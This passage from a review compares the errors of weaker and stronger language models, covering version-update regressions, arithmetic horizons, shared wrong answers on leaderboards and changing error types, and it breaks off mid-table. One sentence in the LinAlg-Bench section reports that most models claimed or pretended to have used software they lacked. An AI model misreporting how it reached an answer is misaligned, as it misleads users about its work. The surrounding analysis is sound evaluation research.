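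Those scores also depend on knowing which problems the old model solved. When Sheng and Lu ranked all MMLU-Pro questions without this knowledge, the new model's confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63. They also sent the riskiest 10% of problems back to the old model. In one programming comparison, this recovered 29% of the lost problems and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In another, it recovered 31% but left accuracy unchanged, because the old model failed other problems that the new one would have solved.

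### Problems that people find easy

A difficulty scale built from models' answers need not match what people find difficult. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) start by noting that models can solve very hard college-level mathematics and still fail at some basic arithmetic.

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, looked for the smallest problems of this kind. He defines a model's zero-error horizon as the largest size up to which it solves every problem. To find it, he works up from the smallest problems until the model makes a mistake. He tested a December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without a calculator or other tools, and asked it for only the answer.

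GPT-5.2 multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126 correctly, then gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. Asked whether a string of ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones, it first failed at five characters, answering "odd" for 11000. It accepted a string of eleven parentheses as balanced, although an odd number of parentheses can't balance. It also said that a simple network of five points needed three colours to give connected points different colours, when two are enough. In January 2026, the version on OpenAI's website that reasons before answering still often got the parentheses wrong.

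A strong model can therefore fail on problems that look easy to people. Sato reports these failures only for GPT-5.2, so they don't show whether the errors are new to stronger models. Weaker models may fail on the same strings, in which case the problems are hard for language models in general and fit well on a single scale of difficulty.

His tests of seven sizes of Qwen2.5 include a clear exception to nesting. He asked each model for all 9,801 products of two numbers from 1 to 99. The model with 3 billion parameters got 79.3% right and the one with 1.5 billion got 75.9%. Yet the smaller model made no mistakes with numbers up to 20, while the larger one got at least one product wrong whose larger factor was 16. The smaller model also had the longer horizon with three of four other wordings. A single mistake ends a horizon, so these results show that the larger model makes some new errors,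 but not how common they are.

The kind of arithmetic error also changed with model size. Sato calls an error structured if the answer is off by a multiple of ten up to 100, which might result from a mistake in carrying a digit. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model answered 1,006 instead of 986 for 34 × 29.

| Qwen2.5 parameters | Zero-error horizon | Errors in 9,801 products | Structured errors |
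|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 4,412 | 58% |
| 1.5 billion | 20 | 2,360 | 78% |
| 3 billion | 15 | 2,032 | 76% |
| 7 billion | 22 | 668 | 84% |
| 14 billion | 26 | 287 | 87% |
| 32 billion | 33 | 140 | 86% |
| 72 billion | 42 | 141 | 90% |

The number of structured errors fell from 2,569 in the smallest model to 127 in the largest, while all other errors fell from 1,843 to 14. Most of the largest model's errors are therefore of a type that the smallest model already made often.

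Sato interprets the change as a move from memorized products towards a procedure like long multiplication. Two other results support this. The smallest models did better on products that appear often in a large collection of web text, but this link almost disappeared in the largest models. Having to carry a digit also reduced accuracy more in large models than in small ones. The evidence is indirect, because an answer can be off by 20 for reasons other than carrying, and models whose wrong answers are generally closer to the correct answer will make more errors within 100 of it.

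### Several abilities instead of one

A stronger model can also fail where a weaker one succeeds because it has improved at some things and not others. Zhou and colleagues developed 18 scales for what a question requires, including logical reasoning, several areas of knowledge and understanding what other people believe. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. The researchers then placed 15 language models on the same scales based on their results.

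In one of their illustrations, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question needs more of the second ability than it has. A second model with abilities of 1, 4, 2 and 2 would probably succeed, even if it did worse overall on a test that mostly needed the third ability. If the first model replaced the second, its failure on this question would be a new error, explained by its lower score on the second ability.

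Such uneven improvement seems likely in practice. Zhou and colleagues found that models' scores on the knowledge scales depended mainly on size, while models trained to reason at length gained most in areas such as logical and quantitative reasoning. If a small reasoning model replaced a larger model without such training, it might solve more problems overall but fail questions about rare facts that the larger model answered correctly. Predictions from the 18 ratings were more accurate than those of other methods, especially on new tasks, which suggests that the demands of a question help predict which models will fail it.

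Two of the 18 scales cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. One is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorized a familiar one. The other is length. Suppose a question contains ten easy sums and counts as solved only if all ten are right. A model that gets each sum right 99% of the time will fail about 10% of such questions.

### How many errors each account explains

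Even if models differ only along a single scale of ability, noise can regularly make a stronger model fail problems that a weaker one solves, although the stronger model is better at every level of difficulty. The next table shows the results of the item response theory formula for 1,000 invented problems in five groups of 200, with the stronger model's ability set one unit higher than the weaker model's.

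| Difficulty | Weaker model solves | Stronger model solves | Expected new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 98% | 99% | 2 |
| Easy | 88% | 95% | 9 |
| Medium | 50% | 73% | 27 |
| Hard | 12% | 27% | 18 |
| Very hard | 2% | 5% | 4 |

The weaker model solves 50% of the problems and the stronger one about 60%. About 60 of the stronger model's 402 errors (15%) are on problems the weaker model solved, which is close to what Sheng and Lu found on MMLU-Pro. The stronger model's failures can therefore be a subset of the weaker model's, apart from noise, and still include a steady rate of regressions.

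They are compatible partly because "noise" in this formula includes everything that ability and difficulty don't predict, both lasting quirks of a particular model and differences between runs. Depending on how widely the difficulties are spread, the formula can produce almost any share of new errors between zero and the share expected if errors were independent. The number of flips between two models therefore can't refute a single scale. That would require evidence about which problems flip, or whether they flip again after retraining.

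In the invented example, three quarters of the new errors are on medium and hard problems, and few are on problems that the weaker model was almost certain to solve. If the weaker model's successes were ranked from least to most certain, a lost problem would come before a kept one about 87% of the time. Sheng and Lu used the old model's confidence as the measure of certainty and found figures of 74% to 84% on MMLU-Pro, so most flips there look like borderline cases. Chance would give 50%, and the figures were only 54% to 68% on GSM8K and 44% to 64% on HumanEval. A single scale explains those flips poorly, unless confidence is a poor measure of certainty. For written solutions, confidence was the average token probability, which reflects how predictable the wording is as well as how likely the answer is to be right.

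Retraining gives more direct evidence. If ability lay on a single scale, the stronger model would be at least as likely as the weaker one to solve each problem, but Zhong and colleagues found that BERT-Large was less likely than BERT-Mini to be right on at least 1% to 4% of items. On 0.9% of MNLI items, BERT-Mini was almost always right and BERT-Large almost always wrong. These items account for about 5% of BERT-Large's errors, or between 3% and 4% if we count only items whose labels the researchers judged correct. Chance differences between training runs explain a larger share, about 31% of BERT-Large's errors on MNLI and 21% of BERT-Mini's by the researchers' breakdown.

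Strict nesting can't explain any of the new errors, those the new model makes on problems the old model solved. Across the five version updates, these make up 11% to 22% of the new model's errors on MMLU-Pro and about 17% to 41% on GSM8K. A fixed rate of regressions accounts for the new errors but not for the 78% to 89% on MMLU-Pro, and roughly 59% to 83% on GSM8K, that the old model also made. A single scale with noise explains the shared errors and could explain most of the new ones too, but in BERT it fails for at least 3% to 4% of the larger model's errors. Sheng and Lu ran each model only once, so their data can't show how many of the newer models' regressions would recur in a second run.

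## Whether models that fail on the same problem give the same wrong answer

In the version updates that Sheng and Lu studied, the old model had also failed most of the MMLU-Pro questions that the new model failed. The two models may still have picked different wrong options, so giving the same wrong answer is a stricter test than failing on the same problem.

Two models that pick at random among three wrong options give the same answer one time in three. With ten options, nine of them wrong, the rate is one in nine. In the earlier example of 1,000 problems, both models failed 150. If they gave the same wrong answer on 90 of these (60%), the stronger model would share the weaker model's answer in 90 of its 200 errors, or 45%.

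### Agreement across hundreds of models

Kim and colleagues counted matching wrong answers on two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options, and the Hugging Face leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance.

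We would see these averages if one model copied the other's wrong answer in 40% of shared failures on Helm, or 34% on Hugging Face, and picked a wrong answer at random in the rest. Some pairs almost always gave the same wrong answer. Two Llama models, one of which probably adds image input to the other, matched on 97% of their shared failures. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

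Kim and colleagues used a regression to find out which pairs match most, estimating the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. On Hugging Face, having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture (the underlying network design) raised it by 7.6. A large difference in size lowered it by about 2 points. On Helm, where many models are proprietary and information about their architectures wasn't consistently available, having the same developer raised agreement by 2.2 points. Shared developers and architectures explain only part of the agreement, since the regression still predicts that two otherwise average Hugging Face models with neither in common will match on 40% of their shared failures.

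More accurate models also agreed more, and the effect was strongest when both models were accurate. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA, their measure of agreement that corrects for chance. They used published answers from 130 models to MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups, both for all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and for most Big-Bench Hard tasks, which have at most 250 questions each.

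CAPA rises both when two models fail on the same questions and when they choose the same wrong options. Error consistency, which doesn't depend on which wrong option each model chooses, also rose with accuracy in this data, so at least part of the trend may come from models failing on the same questions more often. The trend doesn't seem to come only from stronger models being more confident, because CAPA also rose when Goel and colleagues used only each model's top choice.

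Their results on architecture suggest that later training matters too. They compared a Falcon3 model built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, with transformers of similar accuracy. Among models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), CAPA between the Falcon3 transformer and transformers from other developers was 0.02 to 0.04. Among instruction-tuned models, the corresponding figure was about 0.16 to 0.17, higher than the 0.11 between the two Falcon3 designs. Similar instruction data could explain the higher values, but the comparison covers only a few models.

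### Pairs of unequal strength

High agreement between two strong models doesn't show that a strong model repeats a weak one's answers. Goel and colleagues measured the trend only within groups of models with similar accuracy, so their result doesn't cover pairs of a strong and a weak model. They also trained strong models on weak models' answers in 12 weak–strong pairs, but the tasks had only two options, so two models that both failed a question had to give the same wrong answer.

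Kim and colleagues plotted the agreement between every pair of models but gave no averages for pairs with unequal accuracy. Their regression allows an indirect estimate because it includes each model's accuracy and the product of the two accuracies. The table shows its predictions for models from different developers, with "weak" and "strong" meaning one standard deviation below and above the average accuracy. The Hugging Face predictions also assume that the models have different architectures and are average in other respects.

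| Pair | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Two weak models | 52% | 39% |
| One weak and one strong model | 58% | 38% |
| Two strong models | 74% | 45% |
| Random picks | 33% | 13% |

When a weak and a strong model both fail on a problem, they are therefore likely to give the same wrong answer much more often than chance, but less often than two strong models. Replacing one of two weak models with a strong one raises the predicted agreement by about 6 points on Helm and lowers it by about 2 on Hugging Face. There is no consistent sign that stronger models move towards or away from the wrong answers of weaker ones.

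The Hugging Face regression predicts 52% agreement between two models of unequal accuracy that share a developer and architecture, which is the most relevant comparison for a developer updating a model. Individual pairs can differ a lot from these predictions, since the regression explains about a third of the variation on Hugging Face and three fifths on Helm. The Hugging Face models also came from the 500 most accurate on that leaderboard, so even the weak ones were fairly strong for their time.

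In another experiment, which compares unequal pairs more directly, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and marked other models against it. A weaker model gains a mark when both models give the same wrong answer, and loses one when it is right and the model supplying the key is wrong. In the 1,000-problem example, the weaker model would gain 90 marks and lose 50, so its accuracy would appear to be 64% instead of 60%. This method tended to inflate the scores of models less accurate than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same developer. In these pairs, the two models gave the same wrong answer on more questions than the stronger model got wrong and the weaker one got right.

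Random matches could also inflate scores if the stronger model made few new errors. On Hugging Face, though, random picks would match on only 13% of shared failures, so they could raise a weaker model's score only if fewer than about 11% of the stronger model's errors were new. In the five updates that Sheng and Lu studied, between 11% and 22% of the stronger model's errors on MMLU-Pro were new. If the share was similar for these pairs, the inflation suggests that the models matched more often than they would by chance.

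### Wrong options that most models choose

The main objection to these results is that some wrong options are more plausible than others. A question may have one wrong option that follows from a common misunderstanding and two that are easy to rule out. If weak models that fail a question pick the most plausible wrong option 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time, two of them would give the same wrong answer on about 54% of their shared failures (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), even if they had nothing else in common.

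Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may also tend to choose wrong answers closer to the correct one. If strong models picked the three wrong options 85%, 10% and 5% of the time, two of them would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both missed. A weak and a strong model would match on about 62%. These rates are based on invented numbers, but they are close to the Helm predictions of 52%, 58% and 74%. The whole Helm pattern, including the increase in matching answers as accuracy rises, could therefore occur simply because models tend to pick plausible options.

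The stronger model would still give the same answer as the weaker one in these cases. But the match would depend partly on which answer options the test included, and it might disappear on a problem without answer options.

Some tests seem to have popular wrong options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, so that model must have been right on at least 39% of the questions where the vote was wrong. Strong models can avoid a popular wrong answer, even if they share many others.

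*ADAGE* (2026), a study of analogical reasoning in three languages, measured the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular wrong option on each question. The average was 53% in Amharic, 62% in Japanese and 65% in Arabic, compared with 33% if wrong answers were spread evenly. But 33% is too low a baseline when few models fail a question. If only three fail and each picks at random among three wrong options, the most popular option will receive 63% of their answers on average. The figures are therefore weaker evidence that models share wrong answers than the comparison with 33% suggests.

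*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) suggests one reason different models choose the same wrong option. In its questions, the wrong option fits a strong association, such as a well-known award or office, but another condition in the question rules it out. A model that relies on the association will choose it. At least one of eight model settings failed 1,489 of the 2,925 questions, but all eight failed only ten.

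Two models can also give the same wrong answer because they prefer the same position in the list of options. *ADAGE* found that Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, chose option D in 89.6% of cases. Two models with this preference would usually give the same wrong answer, whatever the question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) controlled for such preferences when comparing GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. It shuffled each model's wrong answers between questions, which kept the model's preferences for particular letters but broke any link to the content. One comparison had only 12 shared wrong answers, too few for a statistically significant result.

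### A baseline from other models' answers

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied whether models that write differently also fail differently. To compare how 38 models write, they collected 50 responses from each to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program compressed two models' responses together, since texts with more patterns in common compress better together. They adjusted the measure to reflect the order of the characters and not just their frequency. They estimated how popular each wrong answer was using the other models in the study.

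They then ran each model five times on questions from ten test sets, including multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems with numerical answers. To save money, they used only some of the questions from the larger sets. Comparing every run of one model with every run of another gives up to 25 pairs of answers per question. Their agreement score is the number of pairs in which both answers are wrong and identical, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. An answer that a model gives only occasionally therefore counts for less than one it gives every time.

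To calculate the agreement expected by chance for two models, Tieman and Markou set those two aside and used the other 36. For each question, they calculated how often two wrong answers from these other models matched. The rate is high when there is one popular wrong answer. They averaged it over the questions and combined it with the two models' error rates, e₁ and e₂:

expected agreement = average match rate × e₁e₂ / (e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂)

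If the two models' errors are independent, the fraction is the chance that both are wrong given that at least one is. The final score uses the same correction as error consistency, so a score of zero means the models agree no more than expected.

Some correlation remained after this correction. The average score was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for the pairs whose writing differed most. More similar writing still went with higher scores on all ten test sets after Tieman and Markou controlled for the models' accuracy, the gap between their accuracies and how similar their responses were in meaning. But on six of them, the result was too uncertain to show a relationship.

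This does not mean that the two models chose the same wrong answers more often than the other models did. Tieman and Markou point out that their score reflects both how often two models fail on the same problems and how often their wrong answers match. In the 1,000-problem example, the error rates are 0.4 and 0.2, so the fraction in the formula is about 0.15. If other models' wrong answers match 60% of the time, the expected agreement is 0.09. If our two models also match on 60% of their shared failures, their observed agreement is 90/450, or 0.20, and their corrected score is about 0.12.

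That score is within the range Tieman and Markou report, but it comes entirely from both models failing 150 of the same problems, when independent errors would produce 80. The remaining correlation in Tieman and Markou's study could also come from models failing the same problems. Their results therefore weaken the idea that popular wrong answers explain all correlated failure, but don't show whether popular wrong answers explain why two models that fail the same problem give the same answer.

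The baseline also mixes strong and weak models. If the other models were an equal mix of the invented strong and weak models above, their wrong answers would match about 63% of the time. That is close to the 62% for an unequal pair but well below the 74% for two strong models, so the strong pair would seem more similar than the baseline explains. The baseline would work better for comparing a weaker model with a stronger one, but Tieman and Markou do not report scores by accuracy gap. A more direct test would use only the questions that both models fail and compare the pair's match rate with that of other pairs with a similar accuracy gap.

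### From matching answers to matching reasoning

The leaderboard results also contain no written reasoning to compare. The Helm models selected an option directly, and Kim and colleagues took the top-ranked option from each Hugging Face model. The Hugging Face answers that Goel and colleagues used also came without a chain of thought. When two models choose the same wrong option, we therefore can't find the first wrong step that led to it.

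Two models can reach the same wrong answer through different reasoning, as in the kennel example, and multiple-choice questions add another way for this to happen. One model might make a calculation error that gives one of the listed numbers, while the other gets an unlisted number and picks that option because it is closest. Two models that make the same error can also choose different options if their result isn't listed and both have to guess.

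*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compares the reasoning that language models write for the same question in different languages. When the answers in two languages were both wrong, the steps were only slightly more similar if the answers matched (average similarity 0.834, 225 pairs) than if they differed (0.816, 137 pairs). The comparison is between languages, not between weaker and stronger models, and an overall similarity score can miss a single wrong step in two otherwise similar solutions.

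## How the mix of error types changes as models get stronger

Two models can fail on different problems and still make the same types of error, such as arithmetic slips or deductions that don't follow from earlier steps. Researchers sort each model's errors into types and compare the mix across models. The result depends on whether they measure how often each type occurs or its share of the model's errors.

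Suppose that two models attempt the same 1,000 problems and make these errors:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic errors | 60 | 6 | −90% |
| Logical errors | 40 | 24 | −40% |
| All errors | 100 | 30 | −70% |
| Logical errors as a share of all errors | 40% | 80% | doubled |

The rate of an error type is how often it occurs per problem or per step, and its share is its fraction of all the model's errors. Here the rate of logical errors falls from 4% of problems to 2.4%, while their share doubles. A share rises whenever a type declines more slowly than errors overall, so a rising share doesn't show that a model has become worse at anything. In Sato's multiplication tests, for example, the largest model made far fewer structured errors than the smallest, but they made up a larger share of its mistakes. Someone who maintains an error catalogue needs the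 share to decide which examples to add more of, and the rate to tell whether the new model makes an error more often than the old one did.

Rates can also mislead if annotators record only the first error in each solution. Suppose the weaker model makes an early arithmetic slip in 500 of 1,000 solutions, and a fifth of the other 500 contain an unsupported deduction. The annotators record 100 unsupported deductions. If the stronger model makes an early slip in only 100 of 1,000 solutions, and a fifth of the other 900 contain an unsupported deduction, they record 180. The recorded rate almost doubles, but only because fewer solutions contain an early slip that is recorded instead.

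### How ARBOR classifies the steps of a solution

Li and colleagues measured rates on the same questions for three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, all of which reasoned at length before answering. The questions came from three tests. In ZebraLogic, the model must use clues to work out who lives in which house. In the 24 Game, it must combine four numbers to make 24, and in PlanBench, it must list actions, such as moving blocks, that lead to a goal.

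The ARBOR method reconstructs the state of the solution before each step, because the wording of a step may not show whether it is a mistake. For instance, switching to another line of reasoning is sensible if the current one has failed, but premature if it could still succeed.

A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, first reads each step and gives it one of seven labels: deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, checking a result, rejecting something, committing to an answer, repeating an earlier result, or none of these. It also puts the content into a standard form, so that two ways of saying who lives in the fifth house count as the same fact. On each task, it matched at least 89% of the reference labels, ignoring differences that would not affect the later stages.

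An ordinary program then applies the operations in sequence to build a tree. Each point in the tree holds an intermediate result and everything the model had established on the way to it. The program starts a branch when the model proposes a new hypothesis and closes it if the model rejects that hypothesis. Because the tasks have exact rules and a limited number of possibilities, the program can also check whether a result follows from the earlier ones, whether a correct solution is still reachable, and whether a final answer is correct.

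Finally, the program compares each step with the tree as it stood before that step and uses fixed rules to detect eleven types of failure. In one house puzzle, for example, the 8-billion-parameter model split the problem into two cases at step 66. At step 86 it abandoned Case 2, which could still have led to the solution, so ARBOR recorded underthinking. At steps 87 and 88 it rederived a result from step 68, which counts as repetition. Step 90 contradicted the assumption behind Case 1, which counts as an unsupported deduction. The model ruled out Case 1 at step 112 and left it at step 113, which ARBOR classified as a justified switch.

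### What changed between three sizes of Qwen3

To compare model sizes, Li and colleagues used 80 to 88 problems from each test and three solutions to each problem from each model. The table shows how the number of events per 100 steps changed with size for each of the eleven subtypes.

| Subtype | What the model does | 1.7 to 8 billion | 8 to 32 billion | Odds ratio for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
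| *Repetition* | | | | |
| Re-derivation | Derives a result again | −0.14 [−0.23, −0.05] | 0.04 [−0.03, 0.10] | 0.98 |
| Derive-after-prune | Reasons from a hypothesis it has rejected | −0.45 [−0.57, −0.32] | −0.18 [−0.30, −0.07] | 0.66 |
| Redundant re-verification | Checks a result again when nothing has changed | −0.13 [−0.23, −0.02] | 0.04 [−0.05, 0.14] | 0.37 |
| Subgoal churn | Returns to a subgoal without making progress | −0.11 [−0.29, 0.07] | −0.05 [−0.26, 0.17] | 1.28 |
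| *Underthinking* | | | | |
| Branch abandonment | Drops a hypothesis that could still succeed | −0.01 [−0.15, 0.13] | 0.06 [−0.08, 0.20] | 1.07 |
| Subgoal abandonment | Drops an achievable subgoal for good | 0.29 [0.01, 0.59] | 0.02 [−0.27, 0.29] | 1.24 |
| Post-answer attempt | Keeps searching or checking after finding a correct solution | −0.16 [−0.42, 0.10] | 0.03 [−0.20, 0.28] | 0.08 |
| *Unsupported deduction* | | | | |
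| Premature finalization | Commits to an answer that its results or the task contradict | −0.26 [−0.56, 0.03] | −0.14 [−0.45, 0.15] | 10.12 |
| Infeasible derivation | Derives something its results do not permit | −0.29 [−0.38, −0.20] | −0.00 [−0.09, 0.09] | 2.90 |
| False rejection | Rejects a hypothesis that could still succeed, for a false reason | −0.47 [−0.69, −0.25] | −0.18 [−0.45, 0.05] | 0.87 |
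| False verdict | Records a check result that its own results contradict | −0.07 [−0.35, 0.22] | −0.09 [−0.32, 0.12] | 1.70 |

The two columns on size give elasticities with 95% confidence intervals. If the number of parameters grows by a factor of k, the rate is multiplied by k raised to the power of the elasticity. The 8-billion-parameter model is about 4.7 times the size of the smallest, so an elasticity of −0.47 multiplies the rate by 4.7^−0.47, or about 0.48. The last column comes from a larger set of solutions by the 8-billion-parameter model. It compares solutions that contain the subtype with others of the same length on the same task, and a value above 1 means solutions with the subtype were more likely to end in a wrong answer.

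Every error subtype occurred at all three sizes. Five became rarer between the smallest and middle models. False rejection and derive-after-prune fell by about half, infeasible derivation fell by 36%, and re-derivation and redundant re-verification each fell by just under a fifth. Only derive-after-prune clearly fell further in the largest model. Subgoal abandonment rose by an estimated 57% between the smallest and middle models, but its confidence interval barely excludes zero. With 22 comparisons at this confidence level, about one interval would exclude zero by chance even if nothing had changed.

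Li and colleagues conclude that the rates of underthinking and of the subtypes that commit to an answer or judge a result do not fall with model size, but the evidence is weaker for some subtypes than for others. Premature finalization fell by an estimated third or so from the smallest model to the middle one, close to the fall in infeasible derivation, but its interval is much wider, ranging from a 58% fall to a 5% rise. Premature finalization also has by far the highest odds ratio for a wrong answer, though this is partly by definition, since a model that commits to an answer contradicted by the task has given a wrong answer. Infeasible derivation, which has the next highest odds ratio, did become rarer.

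The estimate for branch abandonment (underthinking) is more precise, but the labels behind it are less certain. Four language researchers reviewed steps flagged by ARBOR and confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions but only 32% of the cases of branch abandonment. If the other 68% were false alarms that occurred equally often at every model size, a true halving of branch abandonment would appear as a fall of only 16%. The data don't rule this out, since the interval allows a fall of up to 21%. The reviewers may also have missed real cases, because the text of a solution rarely shows whether an abandoned hypothesis could still have succeeded.

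Underthinking, or abandoning a line of reasoning too early, contributes less to wrong answers than unsupported deduction does. After abandoning a line of reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model typically spent about 21% of the solution's tokens elsewhere before returning to it, if it returned at all, but its odds of giving a wrong answer were almost unchanged. Unsupported deductions were more harmful because the model caught less than a third of them in its own checks.

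Accuracy did not always rise with model size. It rose from 49% to 70% to 75% on ZebraLogic and from 3% to 26% to 57% on PlanBench, but on the 24 Game the smallest model (81%) did slightly better than the middle (78%) and largest (79%) models. The elasticities pool all three tasks, so they may understate how much error rates change when accuracy improves. Pooling could also hide changes in a single task. Accuracy on PlanBench more than doubled between the middle and largest models, yet only one of the eleven pooled rates clearly changed.

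### From arithmetic slips to invented rules

In *SymDiag*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a clearer shift in error types. They compared Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, whose names give their approximate sizes in billions of parameters. Their system translates each step of a solution into Prolog, a logic programming language, then checks whether the premises so far are consistent and whether the step's conclusion follows from them. If the conclusion doesn't follow, the system can produce a counterexample, a case where the premises are true but the conclusion is false.

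The two smallest models often made arithmetic errors and left out necessary premises. Larger models made these errors less often, and structural errors became more prominent. GPT-OSS-20B made relatively few arithmetic errors, but it more often relied on invented rules or treated one kind of object as another. Cui and colleagues suggest that a greater ability to think abstractly also increases the risk of unjustified generalization.

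That explanation requires invented rules to have become more frequent, but the comparison uses only each error type's share of the total. If GPT-OSS-20B made a quarter as many errors as Llama-3.2-1B, the share of invented rules would have to more than quadruple for their rate to rise. So the result is compatible with GPT-OSS-20B making fewer errors of every type, as in the opening example.

Size also varies together with model family. GPT-OSS-20B is the largest of the four models and the only one from its family, so its invented rules could come from its training rather than its size. The two Qwen3 models are the only pair that differs mainly in size, and Li and colleagues compared the same two sizes. They would probably classify a conclusion drawn from an invented rule as an infeasible derivation, an error that was about a third less common per step in the 8-billion-parameter model. Li and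 colleagues used puzzles, while Cui and colleagues used mathematics, science and general questions, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they show why a larger share of invented rules is weak evidence that stronger models invent more of them.

### Sign errors and abandoned calculations

Readers can calculate both rates and shares from published counts for individual models. *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq, 2026) gave ten models 660 problems about square matrices (grids of numbers) with three, four or five rows. The models wrote out their calculations without using software, and a language model labelled the first error in each of the 1,156 wrong solutions.

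Most of the errors are sign errors or hallucinations. A sign error is a result of the right size with the wrong sign, such as −25 instead of 25. Agarwal and colleagues call a solution a hallucination when the model gives up on the calculation or makes up part of it. They sorted the models into three groups by accuracy on determinants of the largest matrices. A determinant is a single number calculated from all the entries of a matrix.

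The strongest group contains OpenAI's o1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The middle group contains GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large. The weakest group contains Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o. The rates and shares below are calculated from the published counts.

| Group | Wrong solutions | Sign errors, rate | Sign errors, share | Hallucinations, rate | Hallucinations, share | Other errors, rate | Other errors, share |
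|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest four | 732 of 2,640 | 8.4% | 30% | 9.4% | 34% | 10.0% | 36% |
| Middle two | 192 of 1,320 | 2.5% | 17% | 6.0% | 41% | 6.1% | 42% |
| Strongest four | 232 of 2,640 | 0.6% | 7% | 4.1% | 47% | 4.1% | 46% |

The weakest group made 221 of the 270 sign errors, or 82%. It also made 63% of all errors, so sign errors were concentrated in that group, but less than the 82% alone suggests. The rate of sign errors fell by a factor of about 14 from the weakest group to the strongest. Hallucinations became less than half as common, although they rose from 34% of errors to 47%. On these figures, stronger models give up or make things up less often than weaker ones.

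The pattern is similar between older and newer models from the same developer. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, sign errors fell from 78 to 3 and hallucinations fell from 70 to 48. From Qwen2.5-72B to Qwen3-235B, sign errors fell from 93 to 4 and hallucinations fell from 63 to 30. Hallucinations made up 59% of GPT-5.2's errors, while errors of other types made up 60% of Qwen3-235B's. The newer models also had a higher output limit on some or all of the tasks, so better training may not explain the whole improvement.

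Agarwal and colleagues grouped the models by their accuracy on large determinants, which exaggerates the decline in sign errors. About two thirds of the sign errors occurred on determinants, so models with few determinant errors of any kind were bound to end up in the strongest group.

### Errors that depend on the problem and the method

The stronger models' errors were also more concentrated in one task, finding the eigenvalues of a matrix (a set of numbers that characterize it). This was the hardest task because it requires a long determinant calculation and then solving an equation. It accounted for 82% of the strongest group's errors but only 39% of the weakest group's. The overall mix of error types therefore depends on both how the models fail and which problems are still too hard for them.

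A single model's mix of errors can also change as problems get harder. When matrices went from four rows to five, sign errors fell from 56% to 20% of GPT-4o's errors, and hallucinations rose from 18% to 57%. That change is larger than the difference between the weakest and strongest groups of models.

Strong and weak models failed in similar ways on a task that all of them almost always failed. When the matrices had five rows, DeepSeek-V3.2 found the eigenvalues in 3 of 30 problems, o1 in one and the other eight models in none. About 80% of the 296 wrong solutions were hallucinations. Most models, including strong ones, claimed or pretended to have used software that they did not have. This suggests that the type of error depends partly on how far a problem exceeds a model's ability. If so, a stronger model could make the same types of error as a weaker one, but on harder problems.

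The solution method matters too. One way to calculate a determinant is cofactor expansion, which breaks the matrix into smaller ones and adds and subtracts their determinants in an alternating pattern. About half of all sign errors were mistakes in this pattern. Gaussian elimination avoids the pattern by subtracting multiples of one row from another until the determinant is easy to read off. For matrices with five rows, o1, Gemini and Qwen3-235B used elimination for 82% to 88% of determinants, while GPT-4o and Llama always used cofactor expansion. The stronger models may have made fewer errors in the alternating pattern partly because they seldom needed it.

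Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the choice of method explained the difference in accuracy. They told five of the weaker models to use elimination on determinants the models had got wrong before. The models solved 9 of 174, and Mistral Large solved 7 of those. The solutions now typically went wrong in calculations with fractions, within the first four row operations. The type of error had changed with almost no gain in accuracy, so a new type of error does not by itself indicate a stronger model.

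The types of error Li and colleagues found also depend on the task, even for one model, so a list of errors from one task would be a poor guide to the same model's errors on another. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model mostly failed ZebraLogic by running out of space after repeating derivations. On the 24 Game, it often failed because it committed to an infeasible result when it already had a correct one. On PlanBench, it accumulated impossible actions that it had checked and accepted.

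### How broad the categories are

As the kennel problem showed, two errors can count as one type or two depending on how narrowly the types are defined. The same choice affects comparisons of whole error mixes. We can see this by splitting the logical errors in the example of 1,000 problems above into missing premises and invented rules:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic errors | 60 | 6 |
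| Missing premises | 35 | 4 |
| Invented rules | 5 | 20 |

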